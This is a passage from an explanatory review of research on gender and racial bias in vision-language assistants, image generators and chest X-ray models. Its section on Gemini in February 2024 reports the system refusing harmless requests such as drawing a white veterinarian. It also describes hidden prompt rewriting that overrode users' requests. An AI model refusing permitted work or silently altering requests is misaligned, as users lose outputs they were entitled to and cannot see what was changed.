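Misreading the pictures does not explain the assistants' failures. When Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of them which person had the attribute in question, the seven were right 90% to 95% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 93% to 94% of the time, yet it almost never abstained.

Larger size helped in the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the fall in abstention shrank from 34.5 points in the smallest model to 9.8 in the largest. It did not help in InternVL3.5. The researchers suggest that sparse models, which use only part of their network for each word, may handle the switch to pictures badly, because the sparse Qwen3.6 did much worse than the dense one. But the sparse model (A3B) did best in InternVL3.5, so sparsity alone is a poor explanation.

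An assistant that guessed at random would also lose points, so abstaining less does not necessarily mean being more biased. When the assistants chose someone, the choice matched the stereotype 85% of the time in text and 73% with pictures. Combining these averages gives a rough estimate that stereotyped answers rise from about 18% of all answers in text to 36% with pictures, while answers that go against the stereotype rise from about 3% to 14%. Pictures therefore seem to produce both more stereotyping and more guesswork. The estimate is rough partly because only 27% of the race scenarios, and none of those on social class, have a stereotype label.

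BBQ has also been public since 2022, so some assistants may have seen its questions in training, which would make their text scores look better. Every Melange question lacks evidence, so the benchmark can't test whether stereotypes override evidence when it is present, as they might in medical question answering.

### When the background moves the score

These comparisons depend on isolating gender, but photographs of men and women also tend to differ in their settings, as in the captioning datasets. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota's team measured how much these differences matter, using four collections of photographs and the questions from the 22-assistant study.

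They began by training classifiers to guess a person's gender from one feature of the picture at a time, such as a list of the objects in it or the background with the person blacked out. They then altered each feature slightly and measured the gap between men and women again in six assistants:

shift = |original gap − new gap| / |original gap| × 100%

| Feature | Accuracy of guessing gender from it (chance is 50%) | Change to the picture | Shift after the weakest change |
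|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 50–60% | Lighter or darker | 0–6% |
| Colour | 56–68% | Different hues | 0–23% |
| Objects | 71–81% | 10% of objects masked | 1–49% |
| Background | 58–66% | Slight blur | 6–175% |

Brightness serves as a control because it carries little information about gender. Changing it had little effect, so the larger shifts are not just a reaction to edited pictures. A check confirmed that the edits did not affect how human viewers perceived gender. Dual encoders were steadier than assistants, shifting by up to 43% after the weakest changes.

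The rankings also changed. On one collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased assistant to the second most biased when the team masked objects. A developer who relied on the original ranking could therefore choose the wrong assistant.

These percentages, like the skew measure for multilingual models, can make small differences look large. A 175% shift could mean that a gap grew from 2 percentage points to 5.5. The team left out only gaps below half a percentage point.

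Hirota's team concludes that current tests reflect reactions to these features "rather than actual gender bias". The experiments support only the narrower claim that the features affect the score. They measure the size of the shift but not its direction, so they don't show whether the background was creating a bias or hiding one. Whether a reaction to the background counts as gender bias also depends on the purpose of the test. If an assistant suggests domestic work for anyone in a kitchen, and more photographs show women in kitchens, women as a group will still get more of those suggestions, but the remedy would have to target the association between kitchens and domestic work.

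The results also don't transfer directly to the 22-assistant study. Girrbach and colleagues cropped their pictures around the person and removed any that suggested a job, while Hirota's team kept the full scene. Cropping removes much of the background, but it leaves clothes, hairstyles and anything in the person's hands.

The team doubts that anyone can build a test without such features, because nobody can label and balance them all. It recommends publishing each bias score together with its average shift, and gives an example. An assistant with a gap of 0.05 and a shift of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. It also proposes a combined score:

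combined score = gap × (1 + α × shift)

The weight α sets how much stability counts. With α = 1, the first assistant scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second ranks better, contrary to the team's example. The order reverses only when α is greater than 2. Publishing both numbers is safer than combining them.

Counterfactual pairs address the problem of backgrounds more directly, because a background that is identical in both pictures cannot explain a difference between a model's answers. GenderBias-VL, a benchmark of occupational bias, uses synthetic pairs. Image generators and editing tools have biases of their own, however, and may change a person's clothes or expression along with their gender, which is why Hirota's team avoided these tools. Even a perfect pair measures the effect of gender only in that scene, so a benchmark built on workplaces may miss biases that appear elsewhere.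 Pairs therefore need checking, and they complement real photographs rather than replace them.

### What refusals hide

A test that compares answers also requires assistants to answer the questions. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks and counted how often assistants refused. On the questions from the 22-assistant study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 98% of the time and GPT-5 97%. Open assistants also refused often, from 71% of the time for InternVL3.5-38B to 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

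The researchers counted "unsure" as a refusal, although it is one of the permitted answers and usually the right one. The high refusal rates are therefore partly good news, but they leave too few answers for a comparison. An assistant that declines to say whether a woman could be a mechanic may also still act on the stereotype in other tasks. Girrbach and colleagues could check for bias behind an "unsure" by reading the probability of "yes", but companies generally don't reveal this probability for their closed models.

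To get around this, Hirota and colleagues stopped asking about the person in the picture. They presented a FairFace portrait as the user's own, with a note such as "I've attached my photo", and gave the assistant one of three unrelated tasks: writing a story about an imaginary person, explaining a term such as "entropy", or answering an exam question. No assistant refused. They then checked whether the results depended on the user's apparent gender or race.

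For stories, they compared how often each job appeared for male and female users. With equal numbers of users, the score for a job is:

score = |stories for men − stories for women| / (stories for men + stories for women) × 100

If 30 stories for men and 10 for women feature a mechanic, the score is 20 / 40 × 100 = 50. The researchers averaged these scores over jobs, personalities and other character details. For explanations, they compared how often a language model rated the version for men or the version for women as more technical. For exams, they compared accuracy.

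| Assistant | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Closed assistants scored lower on average in stories and exams, but none of the 20 assistants scored zero. Stories about men more often featured mechanics, and stories about women more often featured nurses. Some explanations of computer science terms contained more jargon for users who looked male or white. A low score on one task was a poor predictor of scores on the others, as the results for the two InternVL models show.

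The story scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the formula gives each job equal weight, and a job that appears in only one story scores 100 by chance. An unbiased assistant would score above zero, and one that invents more varied jobs could look more biased. Second, the prompt requires the story to state the character's gender, and the researchers allow an assistant to match this to the user's. If the assistant writes about a woman because the user looks like one, and then makes her a nurse, the photograph has determined only the gender, and the stereotype could come entirely from the language model. Comparing stories about female characters written for male users with those written for female users would separate the choice of gender from the choice of job.

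### Asking again in a different way

In *DeepBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also asked about the person in the picture, but adapted their questions to the assistant's replies. One language model writes new questions and learns to favour those that draw out a judgement. A second rewrites each question over three rounds, based on the assistant's previous answer. The right answer is always that the picture doesn't contain enough information.

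In one example, the first question is whether the person has difficulty learning new technology. By the third round, the question is whether a volunteer deciding who may need help in a technology class would expect this person to need more help than the others.

The researchers used five assistants to develop a benchmark of 55,204 picture-question pairs. InternVL3.5-8B abstained on 98.8% of the original gender questions but on only 56.9% of the finished benchmark. Gemma-3-27B's rate fell from 98.4% to 71.6%. These drops are partly by design, because the method selected questions that these assistants got wrong. Questions developed against one assistant also drew wrong answers from others, though larger models were usually less affected. Closed models generally did better than open ones.

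A near-perfect score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will stay neutral when someone phrases the question differently. It is less clear whether each failure shows bias. Li and colleagues count any "yes" or "no" as biased without comparing the answers for men and women, so an assistant that said "yes" about everyone would get the worst possible score despite treating everyone the same. Rewriting a question can also change its meaning. An assistant that says a volunteer would expect an older person to need help might be describing a common prejudice rather than showing bias of its own.

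### Blending two versions of a person

Fine-tuning takes data and computing power, and can damage an assistant's other abilities. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead change how an assistant chooses its next word, without changing its weights.

1. Train simple classifiers to recognise gender from the assistant's internal representations of FairFace portraits. Each one gives a direction along which the representation changes from male to female.
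2. When a user uploads a picture, shift its representation along these directions towards the other gender. This creates a counterfactual version without editing the picture itself.
3. Run both versions and find the layer of the language model, among the middle and later ones, where their predictions for the next word differ most.
4. Blend the two predictions at that layer, giving more weight to the more confident one, and use the result to guide the choice of word.

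As an invented example, suppose an assistant describing a man in a white coat gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7 and "nurse" 0.3. For the version shifted towards female, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so an equal blend of the two gives 0.55 and 0.45. If a woman in the same coat starts at 0.4 and 0.6, and her shifted version gets 0.7 and 0.3, her blend is also 0.55 and 0.45, so the gap between the man and the woman disappears.

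For race, the method creates a version for each of the other groups, which adds computation. It also needs access to the assistant's internal layers, so users of closed models cannot apply it themselves.

Xiao and colleagues report that the method reduced occupational gender bias by an average of 61% on GenderBias-VL and racial stereotyping by 48% on another benchmark, ModSCAN. On a third, VisBias, where assistants described men and women in various occupations, the difference in stereotypical words fell by 38% and the difference in sentiment by 66%. The method did better than four existing ones, with little loss of general ability.

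Blending makes the answers for men and women more alike without teaching the assistant when to decline, as does fine-tuning towards equal probabilities. It could also make answers that depend on gender less precise, as could removing gender from CLIP's embeddings. The best occupational result comes from a benchmark that some of the same researchers built. Its paired pictures differ by gender in much the same way as the two versions that the method blends, so the improvement on VisBias's freely written descriptions may better indicate how the method would perform in ordinary use.

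## Image generators: male defaults and Google's failed correction

A chat assistant can describe a worker whose gender is hidden as "a person", but an image generator usually has to draw someone who looks like a man or a woman. When the prompt doesn't mention gender, most generators draw men for most jobs. Developers have tried to correct this by adding words to users' prompts and by tuning their models. Google's attempt failed publicly in February 2024, and the company responded by stopping its Gemini app from drawing people.

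### How an unspecified engineer gets a gender

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture. When someone types "a picture of an engineer" into a product built on one, gender can enter at several points.

1. **Rewriting.** In some products, a language model expands the prompt before the image generator receives it. It may add "a woman in a hard hat", or a detail such as a beard that implies a gender.
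2. **Encoding the text.** Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder, so if CLIP associates engineers with men, the prompt's embedding can carry that association even though the prompt doesn't mention men.
3. **Starting noise.** Each picture begins from different random noise, which is why the same prompt can produce a man once and a woman the next time.
4. **Removing the noise.** The early steps settle the broad shapes, such as the outline of the hair and shoulders. Later steps tend to add details that fit them.

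A setting called the guidance scale, g, may strengthen the association during the last of these stages. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the results:

estimate = without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt)

A typical value of g is 7.5, so if the word "engineer" shifts the estimate slightly towards male features, the formula makes that shift 7.5 times as large. High guidance makes pictures match their prompts more closely but reduces variety, so it could turn a mild association into a nearly all-male set of engineers. It is unclear how much of the male default comes from this setting.

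Some newer generators, including the one described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), are autoregressive. They build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Each piece depends on the prompt and the earlier pieces, so the model still has to pick a gender at some point.

### Jobs

The best-known early measurements come from *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, who tested image generators on about 150 occupations. They sorted pictures into 12 groups by visual similarity and measured how evenly the pictures of workers were spread across them. The spread was equivalent to an even split over about five groups for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only about two and a half for OpenAI's DALL-E 2. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), by Gupta and Brown, summarises *Stable Bias* as finding that white people and men dominated the pictures.

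Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models are less biased. They gave four versions of Stable Diffusion the same prompts for 20 occupations and compared the 8,000 resulting pictures with US job statistics.

| Stable Diffusion version | Pictures showing men | Women's share minus their share of the US workforce, average over jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points |
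| XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points |

In the pictures from every version, 96% to 97% of engineers were men, compared with 84% of engineers in the United States. Men also appeared in 57.6% of the pictures for ten jobs historically associated with women. For example, women make up 82% of US social workers but 22% of those in version 2.1's pictures. The newest version showed women more often overall, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80% to 88% in the earlier versions.

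The male majority is too large to be the result of classification errors, but the ranking of the versions is less certain. Gupta and Brown generated every picture at 512 × 512 pixels, but XL was designed for 1,024 × 1,024, so the XL pictures may not be typical of ordinary use.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney, a commercial generator, drew a man for 82.1% of prompts that named an occupation and 65.7% of those that described the same role without naming it. The test had only 67 pictures for each kind of prompt, but it suggests that some of the association with men comes from the job titles themselves.

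### Chores and money

Most audits cover only occupations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also tested everyday activities, places and objects. They wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, such as "a person who is mowing the lawn", and reworded each one with "someone", "a friend" and similar phrases. Five open models each generated 200 pictures per prompt, for a total of about 3.2 million.

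An object detector found the people in each picture, and a chat assistant, InternVL2-8B, labelled their perceived gender. The figures were cropped so that the assistant would not rely on the background. The researchers discarded pictures with no identifiable gender or with both men and women. If a model had fewer than 100 usable pictures left for a prompt, they dropped that prompt for that model. From the remaining 2.3 million pictures, they calculated the share showing women.

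| Activity | Pictures showing women |
|---|---|
| Doing laundry | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 66% |
| Making the bed | 65% |
| Cleaning the bathroom | 62% |
| Watering the lawn | 46% |
| Mowing the lawn | 15% |
| Working on the outside of the house | 5% |
| Teaching | 63% |
| Applying for a job | 46% |
| Attending a job interview | 41% |
| Regular work | 34% |
| Making or worrying about money | 24% |

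The models drew more men than women overall, but mostly women for laundry and dishes. They also tended to place women next to jewellery and clothing, and men next to vehicles and metal objects. Most objects still produced a mixture of men and women, whereas most occupations produced almost only men. Women made up about 0% of the installers and about 1% of the construction workers in the pictures, but 96% of the people in nursing jobs. Audits that test only occupations therefore measure gender bias where it is unusually extreme.

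Some results don't follow job statistics even roughly. About 40% of US dentists are women, yet three of the five models drew most dentists as women, perhaps because dental assistants and hygienists are nearly all women and appear in similar pictures. Girrbach and colleagues could measure exaggeration only for occupations, because they had no comparable figures for other activities. Time-use surveys could provide such figures for chores. Without them, a 68% female share for laundry shows a stereotype, but not whether the models exaggerate the real division of labour.

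### Recent OpenAI and Google models

In a September 2026 audit, *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested two recent models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. They used 25 prompts based on university course material, such as a request for a software engineer debugging a project. Each model generated ten images per prompt, and two people labelled everyone shown. The shares below are calculated from the study's combined counts.

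| Picture | Model | Men | Women | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | GPT Image 2 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| One person | Imagen 4 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Group | GPT Image 2 | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Group | Imagen 4 | 64% | 20% | 16% |

All 64 people that GPT Image 2 drew programming alone were men. In its pictures of groups, almost half the people were women, compared with 24% of US computer science students. By that standard, the model shows too few women in pictures of one person and too many in groups. Asking for a group may lead the model to vary the people within the picture, while nothing requires it to vary them across separate pictures of one person.

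Entezami and colleagues describe both models as more balanced when depicting groups, but this is much less true of Imagen 4, whose groups were still only one-fifth women. Results for individual categories also depend on very few prompts. Imagen 4 drew all ten people using AI as women, while GPT Image 2 drew all ten as men. With only ten pictures per model, this is better evidence of how the models respond to a particular prompt than of how they depict AI users in general.

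A model that defaults to men for jobs may still draw mostly women for an unspecified person. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 pictures from four prompts that named no job or activity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew women 93.7% of the time, whereas OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. OpenAI's result depended heavily on the wording. The model drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone". At least 95.9% of the people each model drew appeared white. An automatic classifier assigned the labels, but its errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

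Specifying gender in the prompt also leaves other stereotypes in place. *Strike a POSE* (2026) tested four open generators with prompts that stated the worker's gender. The generators more often drew women posing and men working. The paper's remedy reduced this gap, but partly because the generators drew men at work less often, and it made more of the women look ambiguous in gender.

Generated faces can affect real people too. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 570 US adults judged job applicants. Participants who had seen attractive AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to other candidates in real photographs and put fewer of them forward for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. This is some evidence that a representational harm can become an allocative one, although the researchers chose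 the generated faces for their attractiveness, so ordinary ones might have less influence.

### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

The LAION study found that the training data predicts much of how Stable Diffusion associates words with women or men. Researchers disagree about whether the model also strengthens these associations. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that most of the apparent amplification comes from comparing prompts with poorly matched training captions.

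They generated pictures for 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four prompts and 500 pictures per prompt. They then sampled 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions contained the job title. For each occupation, they calculated how much further the generated pictures were from an even split:

amplification = |women generated (%) − 50| − |women in training (%) − 50|

Women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, so amplification is 15 percentage points. But many of the training captions state the person's gender, while the test prompts do not. Women make up 40% of the training engineers whose captions mention gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. Comparing the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions don't mention gender gives an amplification of 0.

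Captions distort the comparison because people are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of female mechanics have captions that state their gender, compared with 30% of male mechanics. In a collection of 20 female and 80 male mechanics, removing the images whose captions state gender would leave about 6 women and 56 men, reducing the women's share from 20% to about 10%. A model that learned perfectly from the remaining images would draw about 10% women when the prompt is just "mechanic".

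Seshadri and colleagues corrected for this difference by removing captions that state gender and by choosing the captions whose wording was closest to the prompts. Close matches help with job titles that have several meanings. For example, captions containing "president" often describe the head of a company or club, while the generator usually draws a national leader.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
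|---|---|
| Any caption with the job title | 12.57 |
| No stated gender | 8.66 |
| Closest wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest wording and no stated gender | 4.35 |

The two corrections together removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. A further test used the original training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This result is less conclusive than it seems, because most of those captions specify gender, and the generated images matched the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

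The remaining 4.35 points also vary with the prompt. The figure was 8.72 with the prompt "A portrait photo of" a worker, but 1.11, not statistically different from zero, with "A photo of the face of" one. Some of this may come from subtler differences between captions and prompts, and some from CLIP's text encoder. The researchers could not isolate the encoder's effect because OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private.

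The method may also miss some amplification. Seshadri and colleagues excluded every occupation whose majority gender changed between the training pictures and the generated ones. An occupation with 55% women in the training pictures and 20% in the generated ones would be excluded, despite the large shift towards men. The earlier *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) selected training pictures by how well they matched the prompt visually instead of by their captions, and found amplification.

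The correction convincingly explains much of the skew. It makes less difference to users, who rarely write prompts like training captions. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman 10% of the time from a model whose training pictures of engineers are 25% women. The correction also doesn't contradict Girrbach and colleagues or Gupta and Brown, who compared pictures with the workforce, because a model that reproduces its training data faithfully can still exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance if the data already does.

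Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like real prompts. OpenAI instead trained DALL-E 3 on long machine-written captions, as Ramesh describes. If these captions usually mention gender, a short prompt such as "an engineer" is even less like the training text. Expanding the prompt makes it more like that text and also lets the developer decide who appears.

### Changing prompts out of sight

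OpenAI's early efforts began with the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering out explicit images for safety sometimes made the model generate more men and fewer women, which OpenAI then had to compensate for. One likely reason is that women were over-represented in the sexual images that such filters remove, as the *DALL·E 3 System Card* notes.

On 18 July 2022 (the date given in ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*), OpenAI announced a new technique "at the system level" to make DALL-E 2's images reflect the world's population more accurately. It applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

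The announcement didn't explain the technique. Users concluded that OpenAI was adding demographic words to their prompts, and the OpenAI Developer Forum had a thread that same day titled "OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse". A user who typed "firefighter" could not see which words, if any, the system had added.

OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, rewrote prompts more openly. According to UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, OpenAI said it did this to make prompts more detailed, remove the names of public figures and vary the people shown. Users could also get the model's instructions by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes an instruction to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way", especially for occupations and other subjects with a history of bias.

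Some developers who paid to use DALL-E 3 in their own products objected that they had found out about the prompt rewriting by accident. In the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one asked OpenAI to clearly disclose the practice so that customers could decide whether they wanted it. Another replied that customers who disliked the pictures could use a different service.

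### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

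The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which gives two causes.

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.
- The model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive.

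The first cause explains the images of soldiers, and the second explains the refusals. Varying people's appearance would not by itself make Gemini refuse a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a prompt it should follow. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, and the feature would return only after extensive testing.

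Google began to allow generated pictures of people again in late August 2024, initially for paying users and with a newer model, Imagen 3. By January 2026, Balestrio could generate 1,600 photorealistic people with a Google model, and every prompt produced a face. In those pictures, 95.9% of the people appeared white, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with Gemini's pictures in 2024.

### Why a rule about words fails

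Raghavan doesn't say whether Gemini added words to prompts or whether the tuning changed only the models. The failure is easiest to understand by imagining a simple rule that adds a random gender and ethnicity to any prompt that mentions a person without specifying either.

| Prompt | Demographic words? | What the context implies | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | No | Could be anyone | Adds variety |
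| German soldiers in 1943 | No | Almost all white men | Makes the picture wrong |
| A Black teacher in a classroom | Yes, ethnicity | A Black woman or man | Should vary only gender |

The rule treats the engineer and the soldiers alike because neither prompt contains a demographic word. Treating them differently requires knowledge of history, which is not in the text. Mistakes also become more likely as the number of people in the image grows. If the rule makes each of four soldiers a man or a woman with equal probability, all four are men only one time in 16.

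A developer could add exceptions for cases such as soldiers in 1943, Vikings and popes, but no list would cover every historical or cultural setting. A language model with some historical knowledge can do better by inferring what a prompt implies before changing it. OpenAI tested this with prompts such as "the founding fathers", which it expected to produce a particular result every time. DALL-E 3 matched the expected attributes 92% of the time and 4o image generation 97%.

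These scores show that a system can vary the people it depicts for some prompts and still be historically accurate for most others, but they cover only cases with an agreed answer. A prompt such as "NASA engineers in the 1960s" is harder because most of the engineers were men but some were women. An all-male picture leaves the women out, while an evenly mixed one suggests that they faced few barriers. Better historical knowledge can supply the proportions, but someone still has to decide whether every picture should match them.

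### Repair or distortion?

People who support diverse defaults point out that leaving a generator alone is also a choice. The model picks a gender when the prompt doesn't specify one, and without a correction it relies on what it learned from the web's captions. If women are 16% of engineers in the United States but 3% to 4% of those in the pictures, adding women makes the pictures more accurate. Raghavan also argues that variety serves users, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want everyone to have the same ethnicity.

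Critics attributed Gemini's pictures to a political preference. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* contrasts the charge of a "pro-diversity bias" at Google with the view that the company made a good-faith but flawed attempt to show variety. Raghavan's account supports the view that Google's goal was in good faith, but Gemini's refusals still treated groups unequally.

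Someone who favours showing more female engineers today can also object to historically inaccurate pictures, because they give a false impression of who had which role. A picture of Black soldiers in the German army of 1943 misrepresents a regime that persecuted Black people, and adding women to a picture of the founding fathers hides that women were excluded from power.

A separate objection is that rewriting prompts overrides the user, even when the resulting picture is plausible. A novelist may have a particular character in mind, and a researcher may want to see the model's own default. Showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them edit it would largely meet this objection, but developers would still have to decide what the default should be for the many users who never look at the prompt.

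That choice requires a target, and reasonable targets differ widely. For images of engineers, a developer could aim for 16% women to match the US workforce, or 50% to avoid suggesting that the job belongs to men. OpenAI said it wanted DALL-E 2 to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which would mean about half women. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) criticises corrections inside the model as opaque and usually inaccessible to users. It proposes prompting towards an explicit target instead, which at least lets people see what they disagree about.

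### What developers disclose

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures in March 2025 for 4o image generation, the model built into ChatGPT. The company tested prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers, and generated 20 pictures for each.

| Prompts | Model | Men | Women | Prompts that produced more than one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 14% | 35% |
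| Individuals | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% | 46% |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61% | 35% | 95% |
| Groups | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% | 100% |

The last column shows that the new model still drew some kinds of people almost always as men and probably others almost always as women, which the overall percentages don't show. If every prompt for an individual had a 79% chance of producing a man each time, fewer than 1% of prompts would give 20 people of the same gender, but 54% did. Racial balance improved more, with the share of individuals classified as white falling from 90% to 67%.

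OpenAI acknowledged that the pictures still favoured men and said it planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training. It also said there was no single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted defaults suited to each user's location. Users could specify attributes, even historically inaccurate ones.

The figures are useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, but they are a poor guide to how a model behaves in general. Three descriptions of DALL-E 3 differ on which gender it favours. Before prompt rewriting, the people it generated were mostly white, young and female, according to UX Magazine's summary of OpenAI's system card. In OpenAI's 2025 test, 86% of the people it generated were men. *BAFIS* (2026), an independent audit of occupations, found an equal gender split. Differences in the prompts, and in how the system rewrote them, could explain much of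 the disagreement.

OpenAI has since published less about the subject. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, give detailed results for sexual, violent and other prohibited content. Neither reports how often the models draw men or women, or people of different races, when the prompt doesn't specify gender or race, or whether the system adds demographic words to prompts. Google's explanation of the Gemini failure gave the causes but included no test results or tuning instructions.

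Outside auditors can measure the finished pictures, but they cannot easily identify what produced them. When GPT Image 2 draws gender-balanced groups but almost exclusively males when drawing individuals, the cause could be its training, a hidden instruction or a rewritten prompt. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to see the exact text the image model receives and be able to turn off the rewriting.

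## Chest X-ray models: missed disease in women and Black patients

The harms in the earlier cases were mostly representational. A model that reads medical images can also cause allocative harm, because a sick patient it labels healthy may wait longer for treatment. Researchers call this error underdiagnosis. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that CheXzero, a dual encoder for chest X-rays, missed disease more often in women, younger adults and Black patients, and that its gaps between groups were wider than those of three radiologists. Similar gaps appeared in data from several hospitals, but their size and causes are much less certain.

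### How CheXzero reads an X-ray

Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) built CheXzero by further training OpenAI's CLIP on MIMIC, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital, each paired with a radiologist's report. The training works as it did for CLIP, with reports in place of web captions. It uses no disease labels, so the model learns what pneumonia looks like from the X-rays whose reports mention pneumonia.

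To test for pneumonia, a developer writes two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and compares the X-ray's embedding with both. If the cosine similarities are s₁ and s₂, the probability of pneumonia is:

p = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

With similarities of 0.31 and 0.28, p is only about 0.5075. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models and found that all of CheXzero's probabilities were around 0.5. The model still ranked sick patients above healthy ones fairly well, but a developer has to choose a cut-off within a very narrow range. Yang and colleagues used the cut-off that gave the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) on separate validation data.

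Training on radiologists' reports instead of disease labels may not protect a model from biased labelling, because the reports are also human judgements. If radiologists overlooked more disease in one group, their reports would describe more of that group's sick patients as healthy, and the model would learn from X-rays paired with those descriptions.

### Equal accuracy, unequal misses

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still miss far more disease in one. In this invented example, a model reads X-rays of 100 women and 100 men, with 20 sick patients in each group.

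| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients declared healthy | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Healthy patients declared sick | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Correct results | 90% | 90% |

The model makes ten mistakes in each group, but sick women are four times as likely as sick men to go home without a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues therefore compared rates of missed disease. For a particular condition, the rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model labels as not having it. For the label "no finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease, it is the share of sick patients who wrongly receive that label.

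### Five collections of X-rays

| Collection | Location | X-rays | Patients | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 61,927 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | 64,925 | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 67,590 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 5,323 | 5,323 | No |

The labels for sex, age and race come from patients' own reports or medical records, unlike most labels in the earlier cases, which depended on annotators' guesses from pictures.

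Among sick patients in MIMIC, CheXzero wrongly gave the "no finding" label more often to women than to men, to Black patients than to white patients, and to people aged 18 to 40 than to those over 80. The rates were higher still for some intersectional groups, such as Black women. Age made the largest difference, with a gap of around 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest women. The group sizes in the paper match the whole of MIMIC, so these figures apparently include X-rays on which CheXzero was trained. However, Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in CheXpert, NIH and VinDr, which were not used to train the model.

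Yang and colleagues ran a broader test on 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, which physicians had labelled with many different findings. They kept the 48 findings that had more than 100 examples and that CheXzero detected reasonably well. CheXzero missed 31 of the 48 at rates that differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. The gap between adults aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. It reached 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, meaning the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other.

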